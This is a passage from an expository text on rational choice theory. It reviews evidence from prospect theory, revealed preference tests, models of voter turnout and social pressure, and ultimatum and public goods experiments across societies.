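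These findings hold up well. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the original 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries. When they pooled the countries, they replicated 12 of the 13 contrasts between questions that Kahneman and Tversky had used as evidence. The preference for certainty, of which Allais's pattern is an example, appeared in every country. The effects were mostly smaller than in 1979, and the weakest was the tendency to switch from avoiding risks to seeking them when gains become losses. The participants were young and well educated, with a median age of 29, so they don't represent people in general.

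Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of people's pairs of answers and expected utility for only 44 per cent. Part of that gap arises because prospect theory permits more combinations of answers. A pair of questions like Allais's has four possible combinations, of which expected utility permits two and prospect theory permits three. Answers chosen by coin toss would therefore fit expected utility half the time and prospect theory three quarters of the time. Prospect theory did comfortably better than chance and expected utility did worse, but a fair comparison between them has to allow for their different chance rates.

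### Consistency on a budget

Someone who wants to assume only that preferences are consistent can test that assumption without any theory of risk. The test uses revealed preference, the idea that a person who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much.

Suppose that on Monday tea costs £1 and cake £2, and a shopper with £12 buys 2 teas and 5 cakes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and with another £12 she buys 5 teas and 2 cakes. On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket for £9 and had £3 left for more of something, so she must like Monday's basket better. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket for £9, so she must also like Tuesday's better, which means that no utility function fits her choices on both days.

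Contradictions can also run through a chain of several baskets. The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids all of these contradictions, and in 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of purchases obeys the axiom, some utility function fits every one of them. Anyone can therefore use receipts to check a claim about preferences, which can't be observed directly. The test rests on one assumption, which *GARP for Kids* states openly, that people prefer more to less. Without it, a shopper who was indifferent to everything could buy anything and never contradict herself.

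Afriat also proposed measuring how bad a violation is by the fraction to which all budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. This fraction is 9/12, or 0.75, for the tea drinker and 1 for a perfectly consistent person.

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, measured this score in a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each of 1,182 adults divided points between two accounts 25 times, at different rates of exchange. A random draw then decided which account paid out, at 25 cents a point. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent on average to remove the contradictions in a person's choices.

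Scores varied with people's circumstances. Budgets had to shrink by 3.3 percentage points more for people with low incomes than for people with high incomes, and the gap between old and young was 5.1 points. Less educated people and women also scored slightly lower. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher, even after Choi and colleagues controlled for income, education and age. This is a correlation, though it held after they added many further controls.

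Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of how well people make decisions. That is plausible, but it suggests that the score measures a skill rather than conformity to a law of individual choice, since such a law should not hold more strictly for the young and the well-off. The test is also fairly easy to pass. A person who puts every point into the same account scores a perfect 1, even though that account is often the more expensive one and both have the same chance of paying out. When Choi and colleagues extended the test to catch such choices, the average score fell to 0.733.

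### The dress she did not notice

People who fail the test may still be maximising, if they overlook some of their options. Suppose a shopper picks a red dress over a blue one, blue over green, and green over red, but picks red when all three are on offer. Her choices between pairs go round in a circle, yet she may rank the dresses red, blue, green and fail to notice the red one when only red and green are on offer.

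Akgün and Gerasimou (2026), in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, tested this idea on members of an online knitting community, who had chosen repeatedly from menus drawn from four dresses or five ponchos. Ordinary rational choice exactly fitted 70 per cent of people in the dress experiment and 50 per cent in the poncho experiment. One model of limited attention explained 91 per cent of the remaining people in the first experiment and all of them in the second.

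Akgün and Gerasimou then simulated thousands of people who chose at random. The same model explained 37 per cent of them in the dress experiment and all of them in the poncho experiment, where choices from three-item menus were missing from the data. The model's perfect record on the ponchos is therefore no evidence for it, because no set of choices could have contradicted it. It does better on the dresses, but even there, well over a thousand different accounts of what one person wanted and noticed typically fit that person's choices. A rival model, in which people first draw up a shortlist and then choose from it, explained under a tenth of the inconsistent knitters but hardly any of the simulated people.

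### What theories of risk rule out

Economists have recently found ways to measure both sides of this trade-off. Completeness is the share of the predictable variation in behaviour that a theory captures:

completeness = (error of a naive guess − error of the theory) / (error of a naive guess − smallest achievable error)

A theory scores 1 if it predicts as well as possible, 0 if it does no better than the naive guess, and below 0 if it does worse. Restrictiveness is how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. Researchers measure it by generating random patterns of behaviour and checking how far each lies from the nearest pattern the theory could produce. A theory that can produce every pattern has a restrictiveness of 0.

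Einsiedler applied both measures to the Zurich experiment of 2003, in which 179 people put a value on 25 gambles. The naive guess, the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes, had an average squared error of 133.7. Predicting the average answer to each gamble gave the smallest achievable error, 61.7. Prospect theory, with its parameters fitted to the data, had an error of 63.7. It therefore achieved 70.0 of the possible 72.0 reduction in error, a completeness of 0.97, compared with 0.62 for expected utility.

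The formulas alone rule out little. Prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.14 and expected utility 0.34, compared with 0.05 for merely requiring people to value a plainly better gamble more highly. Prospect theory's score of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds, because the theory allows something fairly close to almost any answers the Zurich participants might have given.

But economists who use prospect theory have hundreds of earlier estimates of α, γ and δ, so they don't treat every value as equally likely. Einsiedler counts these estimates as part of the theory. Parameters drawn from them rule out most of what the formulas allow and raise restrictiveness to 0.96 for prospect theory and 0.88 for expected utility. They also predict reasonably well without being fitted to the new data. Prospect theory keeps 66 per cent of its fitted completeness and expected utility keeps 85 per cent.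 By contrast, parameters picked at random from the permitted range do worse than the naive guess. So most of what these theories predict about a new group of people comes from past measurement, and rather little from the principle that people maximise.

The measurements don't hold everywhere, as they would have to for this to amount to a law. The same participants also valued 25 gambles involving losses, and for these the parameters from earlier studies did worse than the naive guess for both theories, largely because of how people treated the two biggest gambles. Across gains and losses together, simply valuing each gamble at its average payout predicted better than prospect theory with those parameters. The parameters also vary by place. For the majority group in a 2005 experiment in Beijing, α was 0.38, γ was 0.24 and δ was 1.34. With those values, the 95 per cent chance of 20 francs is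 worth 8.8 francs rather than 14.6.

### One model for 160 experiments

Prospect theory covers only choices under risk, and Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, object that it does not explain how people learn, plan or explore. As a step towards a unified theory of cognition, they built Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted people's responses better than existing models in 159 of the 160. Critics accept that the collection of experiments is valuable but dispute what Centaur has learned. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* suggests that it may have found a way around the tasks, and *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes altering the instructions to test whether the model understands its tasks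 or relies on superficial cues. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* quotes a warning that results like Centaur's could lead researchers to conclude too early that one model captures human thought. For now, Centaur predicts responses very well, but there is serious doubt about whether it models the mind.

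A model could predict choices perfectly without explaining them. In the Zurich experiment, a list of the average answer to each gamble has a completeness of exactly 1, but it explains nothing. Centaur does far more than such a list, since it also predicts behavior for people and tasks that were not in its training data. But unification requires principles, and no one can state the principles behind Centaur's predictions. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes the same objection.

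A model that predicts choices well can still help people find principles that explain them. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants compared two products by the ratings of four experts, and used Centaur to find choices that a simple rule of thumb had failed to predict. They then revised the rule to weigh the number of good ratings against the rating from the most reliable expert, and it fitted the data about as well as Centaur did. Anyone can read and dispute this explanation, but it covers only one of 160 experiments.

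### Mistakes, idealisations and something to maximise

Many economists regard the departures from expected utility as mistakes that shrink when the stakes are high and people have experience. Savage's change of mind fits this view, and some mistakes surely do shrink. But ordinary mistakes should go in all directions. In the 19-country study, 47 per cent of the pairs of answers departed from expected utility in the direction prospect theory predicts, and only 9 per cent in the other. The older Dutch participants were also no more consistent than the young ones, despite a lifetime of decisions, though ageing may have other effects that hide what they learned. And if expected utility holds only where people have practice and much to lose, it explains the choices of professional traders and regular shoppers but not rare ones, such as choosing a spouse or joining a revolution.

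Another defence treats the theory as an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless slope. This is reasonable up to a point, since expected utility captures about 60 per cent of the predictable variation in the Zurich answers with a single adjustable number, and a market may behave in an orderly way even if its buyers do not. But a physicist can say how much friction there is and when it matters. An economist who makes the same comparison has to say how far people depart from the theory and when that matters, which means admitting that the theory is not literally true of individuals.

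People in the revised theories still maximise something, and this is the strongest defence of the universal claim. A person in prospect theory picks the gamble with the highest weighted value, and the inattentive knitter picks the best dress she has noticed. But the idea of maximising doesn't imply that people will treat a 5 per cent chance as if it were 20 per cent, or that a knitter will miss the red dress when it hangs beside the green one. Psychologists had to discover such things by experiment, and some of their measurements differed between Zurich and Beijing.

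## Why people vote

Voting is also a gamble, in which a person gives up a little time for a very small chance of changing who governs. In 1957 the American economist Anthony Downs analysed it much as economists analyse a purchase. His reasoning implies that hardly anyone in a large electorate should bother to vote, yet millions of people do, and this has embarrassed rational choice theorists ever since.

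### Multiplying by almost nothing

The usual formula, called the calculus of voting, comes largely from William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, who published it in 1968. A person votes if

P × B > C

where P is the probability that her vote decides the election, B is the benefit to her if her side wins, and C is the cost of voting, mostly her time. She multiplies B by P because in every other case the same side wins whether she votes or not.

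In a 2004 review of the subject, the political scientist Timothy Feddersen used a probability of about 8.1 in a billion. At that probability, a cost of one cent is worth paying only if B is more than 0.01/0.0000000081, or about $1.2 million. If voting takes $5 worth of someone's time, victory has to be worth more than $600 million to her.

*Is it Rational to Vote?*, by Dowding, cites estimates of P, the probability that one vote decides the election, that range from 6 in 100,000 to 10⁻⁹⁰, or effectively zero, for American presidential elections. The higher figure comes from modelling each vote as the toss of a fair coin, and the lower one from using a coin that lands heads 49.9 per cent of the time. With 100 million voters, that slight bias gives one candidate an expected lead of 200,000 votes. Chance typically shifts the lead by only about 10,000 votes, so a tie is practically impossible.

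But nobody knows before an election how the country leans to a tenth of a percentage point. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, start instead from what a voter might really know, such as that each candidate will get between 47 and 53 per cent of the vote. The final margin could then be anything from 6 million votes one way to 6 million the other, and the chance that one vote decides the result is about 1 in 12 million. This figure is more believable and ten times Feddersen's, but a one-cent cost of voting still requires a benefit of $120,000.

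People may vote because they overestimate P, their chance of deciding an election. The Canadian political scientist André Blais found that they do overestimate it greatly. But Dowding points out that even these estimates are small, and that few people mention this chance when asked why they vote.

### When everyone else stays at home

So far P has been a fixed number, but it depends on how many other people vote. If everyone else stayed at home because voting seemed pointless, a single voter could choose the government. Universal abstention is therefore not an equilibrium. Game theory lets each person's choice depend on everyone else's, so it looked like a way to explain why people vote.

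The probability P that one vote decides the election rises as other people stay home, but in a large electorate this raises predicted turnout only slightly. Suppose 100 million people may vote, and each would gain $10,000 if their side won and lose $5 by voting. Voting is worthwhile only while P is at least 1 in 2,000. If *n* people vote and P is 1/(0.12*n*), as in the example of the 47 to 53 per cent race, people will drop out until fewer than 17,000 voters are left. Full game-theoretic models with selfish voters also predict turnout below 1 per cent.

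In 1983, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal found equilibria with high turnout, but their model assumes that voters know one another's preferences and voting costs. For instance, if two camps are the same size and everyone knows it, everyone may vote, because one absence would turn a tie into a defeat. Two years later, they showed that the high turnout disappears once voters are unsure about one another. Geys, in *‘Rational’ Theories of Voter Turnout*, concludes that the game-theoretic approach can work well only for small electorates.

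Other theorists changed the rule by which people choose. John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed in 1974 that voters cannot assign a probability to victory, so they choose the option that minimizes their worst possible regret. The worst regret is staying at home and seeing one's side lose by a vote. This rule can explain why people vote, but it ignores P, so it cannot explain why close elections attract more voters. It also implies that someone indifferent between the two main parties must vote if a tiny party she detests puts up a candidate. People who followed the rule would also insure against floods, which most people don't do even when the insurance is cheap.

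Robert Grafstein argued that voting can be rational even if a vote causes nothing. If people who resemble a voter tend to do as she does, her voting is evidence that they are voting too, and this good news makes it rational for her to vote. He compared this to trying to meet a colleague on his way to work. Someone who shares the colleague's tastes can guess his route by asking which one she would take herself. Dowding replies that this works only if the colleague is already walking. The proper comparison with voting is trying to get a colleague to go for a walk by going for one herself, which nobody can do.

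In a 2003 model by Jonathan Bendor and colleagues, people don't maximise but repeat whatever they did at the last election if it turned out well for them, and tend to switch if it didn't. Simulated turnout stays near 50 per cent however large the electorate is. But the model also wrongly implies that most people who voted for the losing side will stay at home next time, while its supporters who abstained will turn out.

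### The satisfaction of doing one's duty

Riker and Ordeshook had offered their own remedy in 1968. They added a term, D, for the satisfaction people get from voting itself, whoever wins:

P × B + D > C

D includes the satisfaction of complying with the ethic of voting, showing loyalty to the political system or to a party, and feeling that one counts in politics. This fits with interviews in which many people say they vote because they ought to. Surveys suggest that this sense of duty brings more people to the polls than any other term in the formula.

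But P × B is so close to zero that the formula reduces to D > C, which means that people vote if they like voting more than they mind the trip. The British political theorist Brian Barry accepted that this might be true but complained that it "does not leave any scope for an economic model". The calculation adds nothing to the assumption that people have a taste for voting.

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made voting central to *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the best-known attack on the theory's use in political science. They argued that rational choice theorists had produced few empirical successes because they started from the theory and looked for ways to save it. Turnout is a good example. The original prediction was clear but false, and theorists then repeatedly changed P, B and C before adding D, which could be as large as they needed. D is an unseen benefit that plays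 the same role as the unseen costs Becker used to explain why people pass up opportunities.

Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, makes the charge more general by separating the claim that people maximise a visible payoff, such as money, from the claim that they maximise utility. Experiments have refuted the first claim. No evidence could refute the second, because nobody can observe utility and a theorist can always add another source of it. If a woman votes in one election and stays at home for the next, the theorist can say that D was larger than C the first time, and that D was smaller or the queue was longer the second time.

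This does not make the theory a tautology, and Hodgson corrects critics who call it one. A triangle has three sides by definition, but the claim that people maximise something could be false, even though no observation could show that it is. Hodgson accepts that a scientific statement need not be refutable, but he objects that a principle compatible with every possible turnout cannot explain the turnout that occurred, so any explanation must come from the assumptions that theorists add.

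But he goes further than he needs to when he argues that inconsistent choices can never count against the theory, since the circumstances always differ slightly from one choice to the next. Someone who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between. That is a fair argument for restaurant meals, and for elections, which are months or years apart. It is much weaker when someone makes inconsistent choices about lottery tickets within a few minutes, because a defender of the theory would have to say what had changed.

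### Is duty a preference?

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen raised a deeper doubt in *Rational Fools* (1977). He describes how economists can define a person's interests so that she promotes them whatever she does. They infer her preferences from her choices, so if she is consistent, she will appear to maximise her own utility even if she is "a raving altruist". Sen calls this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences that are themselves defined by behaviour.

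Sen disagrees with Hodgson's view that nothing could refute such a theory, because the theory requires people to be consistent and they might not be. He admits that it is hard to test in daily life, where people like variety and their tastes change. He guesses that if economists were polled, some would call the theory unfalsifiable, others falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and others plainly false.

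His alternative distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects one's own. If hearing about torture makes a man feel ill, he helps himself as well as the victims by trying to stop it. Commitment can lead a person to act against her own welfare, for example when she feels no worse for knowing about the torture but thinks it wrong and does something about it.

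Duty could be either kind of motive. Suppose Anna feels proud when she votes and guilty when she doesn't. Her motive then resembles sympathy, in that she gets something out of acting on it, and D is a reasonable name for what she gets. Now suppose she feels neither. She would enjoy an evening at home more, but she votes because she thinks citizens should. She gets no satisfaction that could outweigh the cost. A theorist can still give D a value larger than C, but only because he already knows that she voted.

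The thin version of rational choice theory can accommodate Anna, since it lets her put voting first for moral reasons. Dowding argues that people maximise utility by definition, so if someone does her duty, duty is part of her utility function. He is right that many critics confuse maximising utility with being selfish. But on this reading the word "preference" covers desires, habits, principles and promises alike, and Sen argues that an explanation of voting should tell them apart. People with different motives may also respond differently to a change in circumstances. If Anna votes to avoid guilt, a good excuse might keep her at home, whereas she might still vote if she were acting on principle.

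### Rain and close races

Bernard Grofman, an American political scientist, thinks critics ask too much of the theory. People vote for many reasons, some rational and some not, so no simple model will predict whether turnout is 40 per cent or 70. But the theory can predict changes at the margin. Turnout should rise when an election is close or important, and fall when voting gets harder. Economists similarly explain why people buy less bread when its price rises, while taking for granted that they like to eat.

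Rational choice theory has a good record of predicting how turnout changes when voting becomes harder or more expensive. Dowding reports that turnout is higher where the state registers voters automatically and where elections fall at weekends, and lower among people who live far from a polling station. Poll taxes and literacy tests also reduced turnout. These effects matter because the people whom small obstacles deter are disproportionately poor, less educated or disabled. But they are only modest evidence that voters maximise utility, since people who vote largely from habit would also miss more elections if their polling station moved ten miles away.

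The effect of rain on turnout is more informative. The political scientist Stephen Knack found that rain reduces turnout only among people with a weak sense of civic duty. Barry reworked Riker and Ordeshook's data and likewise found that the closeness of an election matters most to people who feel less obliged to vote. So people who report a strong sense of duty vote more or less regardless of the weather or the closeness of the race, and the cost-benefit calculation describes the rest. This would follow if the duty term D were very large for the dutiful, but also if they were committed in Sen's sense and didn't weigh the rain at all.

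Rational choice theory predicts higher turnout in closer elections, and 28 of the 33 studies that Blais collected found it, although any independent effect is small. But suppose a tight race doubles P, the chance that one vote decides the election, from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 50 million. For a voter who would gain $10,000 from victory, the expected benefit of voting rises from a hundredth of a cent to two hundredths, which is too little to get anyone to the polls. Parties also spend more and canvass harder in close races, which may account for much of the effect. If those efforts don't, voters must think that far more than $10,000 is at stake.

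### A vote as a gift

Edlin and colleagues argue that voters do think so, because they care about other people. Consider an election with 1 million voters in a population of 3 million. If each candidate will get between 47 and 53 per cent, P is 1 in 120,000. A selfish voter who would gain $10,000 from victory has an expected benefit of about 8 cents. Now suppose she believes that her candidate would make each citizen better off by the equivalent of $10. Victory is then worth $30 million to the population, and her vote gives them an expected

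$30,000,000 × 1/120,000 = $250

If a voter's ballot has an expected benefit to others of $250, and she values a benefit to someone else at a tenth of a benefit to herself, she should vote whenever it costs her less than $25. The result is the same in a bigger country. With 100 million voters and 300 million people, the chance that her vote decides the election falls to 1 in 12 million, but the total benefit rises to $3 billion, so the expected benefit is still $250.

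They deny that this is D under another name. A sense of duty is the same however close the race, whereas the benefit to others counts only in proportion to the chance that one's vote will bring it about. The model is therefore testable. Turnout should rise with the closeness and importance of the election but hardly depend on the size of the electorate. Of 13 studies on size that Blais reviewed, seven found higher turnout in smaller electorates and six did not, roughly as one would expect if size made little difference. The model also predicts how people vote. Someone with these motives should pick the candidate she thinks best for the country, because her private gain is worth only cents. In the 2001 British Election Study, 66 per cent of respondents thought political activity was a good way to get benefits for groups that people care about, such as pensioners, but only 25 per cent thought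 it was a good way to get benefits for themselves and their families.

This is a much better use of the theory than an unexplained D, and it shows that the old paradox depended on assuming selfishness as well as rationality. But it still needs some generous assumptions. About half the voters believe the other candidate would be better for everyone, and a voter who took their opinion seriously might lower her estimate of the benefit from $10 a person to almost nothing. Edlin and colleagues assume she doesn't. Someone who would pay $25 to give strangers $250 should also give readily to effective charities, and Edlin and colleagues propose testing whether people who give generously vote more.

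Turnout in safe seats is harder to explain. In 1997 the Labour Party won the English constituency of Easington by 30,012 votes. No reasonable forecast could have suggested that one vote might decide the race, so the expected benefit to others from casting one was practically nothing, but people still voted there in great numbers. Duty has to explain turnout in such places, and the model allows for it. In the calculations that Edlin and colleagues use to show that turnout stays at realistic levels, between about 7 and 31 per cent of people would vote in any circumstances, because they enjoy it or feel obliged to.

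Dowding's lesson from Easington is different. He thinks theorists have spent far too much effort on the decisive vote, which "has always been a red herring". Parties want majorities large enough to govern with and seats safe enough to stop defending, and no politician wants to win by just one vote. But a voter who hopes to enlarge the majority adds only one vote to it, so if she feels that she has helped, she is enjoying taking part in a joint effort. He thinks surveys showed long ago that people vote to express support for their candidate, to improve the candidate's chances and because they feel they should, but that most theorists find this answer too boring to accept.

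Expression can't fully explain voting, as he notes. Voters would be upset to learn that their ballots had gone uncounted, many want to keep their choice secret, and some vote tactically for a party they like less. Why people feel a duty to vote still needs explaining, and he leaves this to psychology and evolution. Feeling obligations may have benefited our ancestors, and he suggests that evolutionary game theory, a branch of rational choice theory in which genes are the players, could explain how. This division of labour seems sensible, but it means that the voter is no longer what maximises in the deeper explanation, if anything does.

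### Letters about the neighbours

D can explain voting only if someone measures or changes it without first looking at who voted. Gerber, Green and Larimer did this in Michigan for *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008). Donald Green had attacked rational choice theory with Shapiro fourteen years earlier.

They split D into the private satisfaction of doing one's duty and the social consequences of others knowing about it. In a simplified version of their formula, a person votes if

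P × B + D₁ + *aq* > C

where D₁ is the private satisfaction, *q* is how likely she thinks it is that others will learn whether she voted, and *a* is how much that matters to her. An experimenter can't easily alter her conscience, but he can alter *q*. American voting records make this possible, because the ballot is secret but the fact of having voted is public.

The experiment covered 180,002 households before a primary election in August 2006. Eleven days before the vote, each of four letters went to about 20,000 households chosen at random, and the remaining 99,999 households received nothing. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty, and the first did only that. The second added that researchers would study the household's turnout in public records but would not disclose it. The third listed which members of the household had voted in two elections in 2004, and the fourth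 also listed the neighbours' records. The third and fourth promised an updated list after the election, so people who received the fourth could expect their neighbours to find out whether they had voted.

| Letter | Turnout | Difference from no letter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | |
| Civic duty only | 31.5% | 1.8 points |
| Researchers are watching | 32.2% | 2.5 points |
| Household's own record | 34.5% | 4.8 points |
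| Neighbours' records too | 37.8% | 8.1 points |

An increase of 8.1 points is unusually large for one letter, and about as much as canvassers achieve by knocking on doors. The letters gave people no reason to think the race was closer or the polling station nearer. The pressure could have backfired, since heavy-handed messages sometimes provoke people into doing the opposite, and some recipients did phone to demand removal from the mailing list.

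The effect was about equally strong on people who had voted often and people who had voted rarely. Gerber and colleagues infer that social pressure adds to a sense of duty without strengthening or weakening it. The inference is shaky because they used past voting to measure duty, and regular voters may already have been voting because they worried about what their neighbours would think.

The election was also dull, with only 17.7 per cent of Michigan's registered voters taking part, and the sample left out everyone who had not voted in November 2004. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, reports that the letter about neighbours still raised turnout in three later elections, the last in August 2008, but not in the presidential election that November. People may have forgotten the letter by then, or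 the historic contest may already have drawn nearly everyone whom shame could have persuaded to vote.

The economist Stefano DellaVigna and three colleagues estimated the monetary value of the social part of D. They visited households in suburbs of Chicago where either every registered voter or none had voted in 2010. According to J-PAL's *Voting "Because Others Will Ask" in the United States*, some households got a flyer the day before saying that a surveyor would visit, and others got one saying that the survey would be about voting. Mentioning voting reduced the share of non-voters who completed the survey by 6 percentage points, or a fifth, but made no difference among voters. Non-voters apparently wanted to avoid being asked whether they had voted, while voters were not especially keen to boast that they had.

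At the door, the surveyors told some people that the survey would be eight minutes shorter if they said they had not voted, and offered others $5 to say so. Few voters lied to get the reward, but the share of non-voters who admitted not having voted rose by 12 percentage points. The researchers estimated from the time and money people gave up that being seen as a voter rather than a non-voter was worth about $7 each time someone asked. People expected to be asked roughly five times after a congressional election. The resulting incentive to vote averaged $15 rather than about $35, presumably because non-voters can also lie, though most dislike doing it.

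Fifteen dollars is enough to make up for a fair amount of queueing, and is far more than the selfish voter's 8 cents. DellaVigna and his colleagues also checked the estimate against actual turnout. Before elections in 2010 and 2012, they gave a random set of households a flyer saying that someone would come afterwards to ask whether they had voted. In 2010 the flyer raised turnout by 1.3 points, from 60 per cent, while a plain reminder did nothing. In the 2012 presidential election it had no detectable effect. One would expect a small response, since the flyer added at most one question to the five that people already faced.

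These experiments do give independent content to one part of D, the concern about what others think. The researchers in Chicago measured this concern by what people would give up at their own front doors, and those in Michigan deliberately changed it and saw turnout change too. Barry's complaint no longer applies to this part, because the concern is now a separate step between the premises and the vote, and the experiments could have shown that it didn't matter. The private part, conscience, is as obscure as before. The letter that appealed only to duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points, which could mean that conscience is a weak motive or just that one letter can't do much to strengthen it. People who say they have a strong sense of duty do vote more, but Gerber and colleagues warn that they may praise voting because they are voters.

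The experiments also don't favour maximising over other accounts of why people follow norms. A person who conforms without weighing anything would respond to the letter about neighbours too. The neighbours' disapproval also needs an explanation, since by the original calculation the abstainer has done them no noticeable harm. Gerber and colleagues look for part of the answer in institutions. American turnout dropped sharply after the 1880s, when states introduced the secret ballot and moved party officials away from the polls. Gerber and colleagues suggest that this was partly because people no longer felt watched. Much else was changing in those years, including the size and mobility of the population, so this remains a conjecture. If it is right, turnout could have fallen without any change in people's preferences, because the new rules made those preferences matter less.

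## Sharing and cooperation games in different societies

The voters who got letters about their neighbours all lived in Michigan, and voters elsewhere might have ignored them. Becker, however, assumed that basic preferences differ little between societies. Researchers have tested this assumption by having people in very different societies play the same games for real money. The experimenter sets the options and the payoffs, so if players in two societies behave differently, they probably differ in what they want or in what they expect of each other.

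### Splitting money with a stranger

In the ultimatum game, a proposer gets a sum of money, say £100, and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If she refuses, neither gets anything. They play once and never learn each other's identity. Suppose both care only about money, and each knows this about the other. The responder will accept £1, because it is better than nothing. The proposer foresees this, offers £1 and keeps £99.

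*“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) summarises earlier experiments in which university students don't play this way. Students usually offer half, and they turn down offers of 20 per cent about half the time. Raising the stakes to as much as three months' income makes little difference. But a selfish proposer who expects people to refuse low offers will also make a decent one, so the students may be generous mostly out of prudence. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, students most often give nothing.

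Nearly all the early evidence came from students, so Henrich's team ran the ultimatum game among foragers, herders and farmers in 15 small-scale societies in 12 countries. The stakes were at least a day's local wages.

| Society | Mean offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, foragers in Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane, slash-and-burn farmers in Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
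| Au, foragers and gardeners in Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, herders in Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, former foragers in Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera, whale hunters in Indonesia | 58% | not comparable |

(In Lamalera, the researcher showed responders invented offers.)

The selfish prediction failed in every society, but in different ways. In about half the societies, responders did behave as selfish people would. Tsimane responders, for example, accepted every offer, although nearly half were 30 per cent or less. The Hadza refused 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers of more than half, which students rarely receive, about as often as low ones.

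Many of the unusual results in these games resemble local habits. Hadza hunters share meat because they fear gossip and ostracism, and some wait outside camp until dark to sneak it home. In much of New Guinea, people often decline large gifts because accepting one obliges them to repay the giver on terms the giver may choose later. Lamalera crews divide each whale they catch by strict rules among the hunters, the sailmaker and many others.

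Henrich and colleagues also ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depend on working with non-relatives, and by an index of market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. Offers were higher in societies that ranked higher on either measure, and the two rankings together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in mean offers. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, a shorter account by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues from 2001, used market exchange alone for the second ranking and put the figure at 68 per cent.

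The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a small number of societies, and the researchers ranked them by standing in a line and swapping places until nobody needed to move. They could not tell whether markets make people fairer or fairer people trade more. Within societies, people who did more wage labour usually offered no more than their neighbours, and Tsimane villages near the market town offered no more than remote ones. If trading with strangers teaches fairness, one would expect at least some difference in these comparisons.

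### Fear, risk and family

Selfish proposers might still make generous offers because they fear refusal. To test this, Henrich and colleagues calculated, where they could, which offer would have earned a proposer the most, given what responders in that society refused. Average offers were above that amount nearly everywhere, and an ordinary dislike of risk doesn't explain the gap. For it to explain the offers of the Shona of Zimbabwe, the Shona would have to value a gamble worth $4.50 on average at only 4 cents. Extreme pessimism about refusals would explain the gap, but it can't explain giving in the dictator game, where recipients can't refuse. In that game the Orma gave 31 per cent on average, the Tsimane 32 and the Hadza 20, and few people gave nothing.

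The best comparison comes from a community in Ecuador where Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal. The Achuar offered 43 per cent of the stake on average and the Quichua 25. Each group had only about 15 proposers, and the groups may have had different ideas about what responders would accept. Still, the difference can't come from prices, incomes or the rules of the game, where Stigler and Becker told economists to look.

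Henrich, in *Do Markets Make Us Fair, Trusting*, argues that the games measure norms for brief dealings with strangers over cash. Low offers from the Machiguenga therefore don't show that they are selfish in general. A man who keeps most of the money may be putting his family ahead of someone he will never meet. On that view, people in Peru and Los Angeles might care equally about others but differ over which others count. They would still share a preference, but one too general to predict what anyone will offer.

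### Four players with twenty tokens each

In the public goods game, players decide whether to produce something together, rather than how to divide existing money as in the ultimatum game. In a common version, four players each have 20 tokens and decide, without consulting each other, how many to put into a joint project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, including those who gave nothing.

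If all four contribute everything, each earns 0.4 × 80 = 32. If Anna keeps her tokens while the others contribute theirs, she earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and they earn 24. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. A token is worth 1 to Anna if she keeps it and 0.4 if she contributes it, whatever the others do. Selfish players will therefore contribute nothing, even though they would all earn more if everyone contributed.

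Mancur Olson made this problem central to political science in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by arguing that members of a large group do better by leaving the work to others. Until then, people had often assumed that groups with a common interest, such as workers or consumers, would act on it. In the game, each token a player gives becomes 1.6 tokens, shared equally by the group. The giver gets back 0.4 tokens in a group of four, but only 0.0016 in a group of 1,000.

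Olson allowed for exceptions. In a small group, one member may gain so much that she pays the whole cost herself, as a shipowner might pay for a lighthouse if most of the ships passing it were hers. A large group can force its members to contribute, as a state does with taxes, or offer something that only contributors receive. Olson thought American doctors joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. These exceptions make the theory more useful, because they give researchers a reason to look at what a successful organisation gives its members privately, but they also make it harder to refute, since nearly every organisation gives its members something.

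Players in the laboratory at first contribute more than Olson's argument suggests. Students who play once contribute 40 to 60 per cent of their endowment on average. When the same people play repeatedly, contributions fall towards zero, which is closer to what his argument suggests.

### Paying to punish

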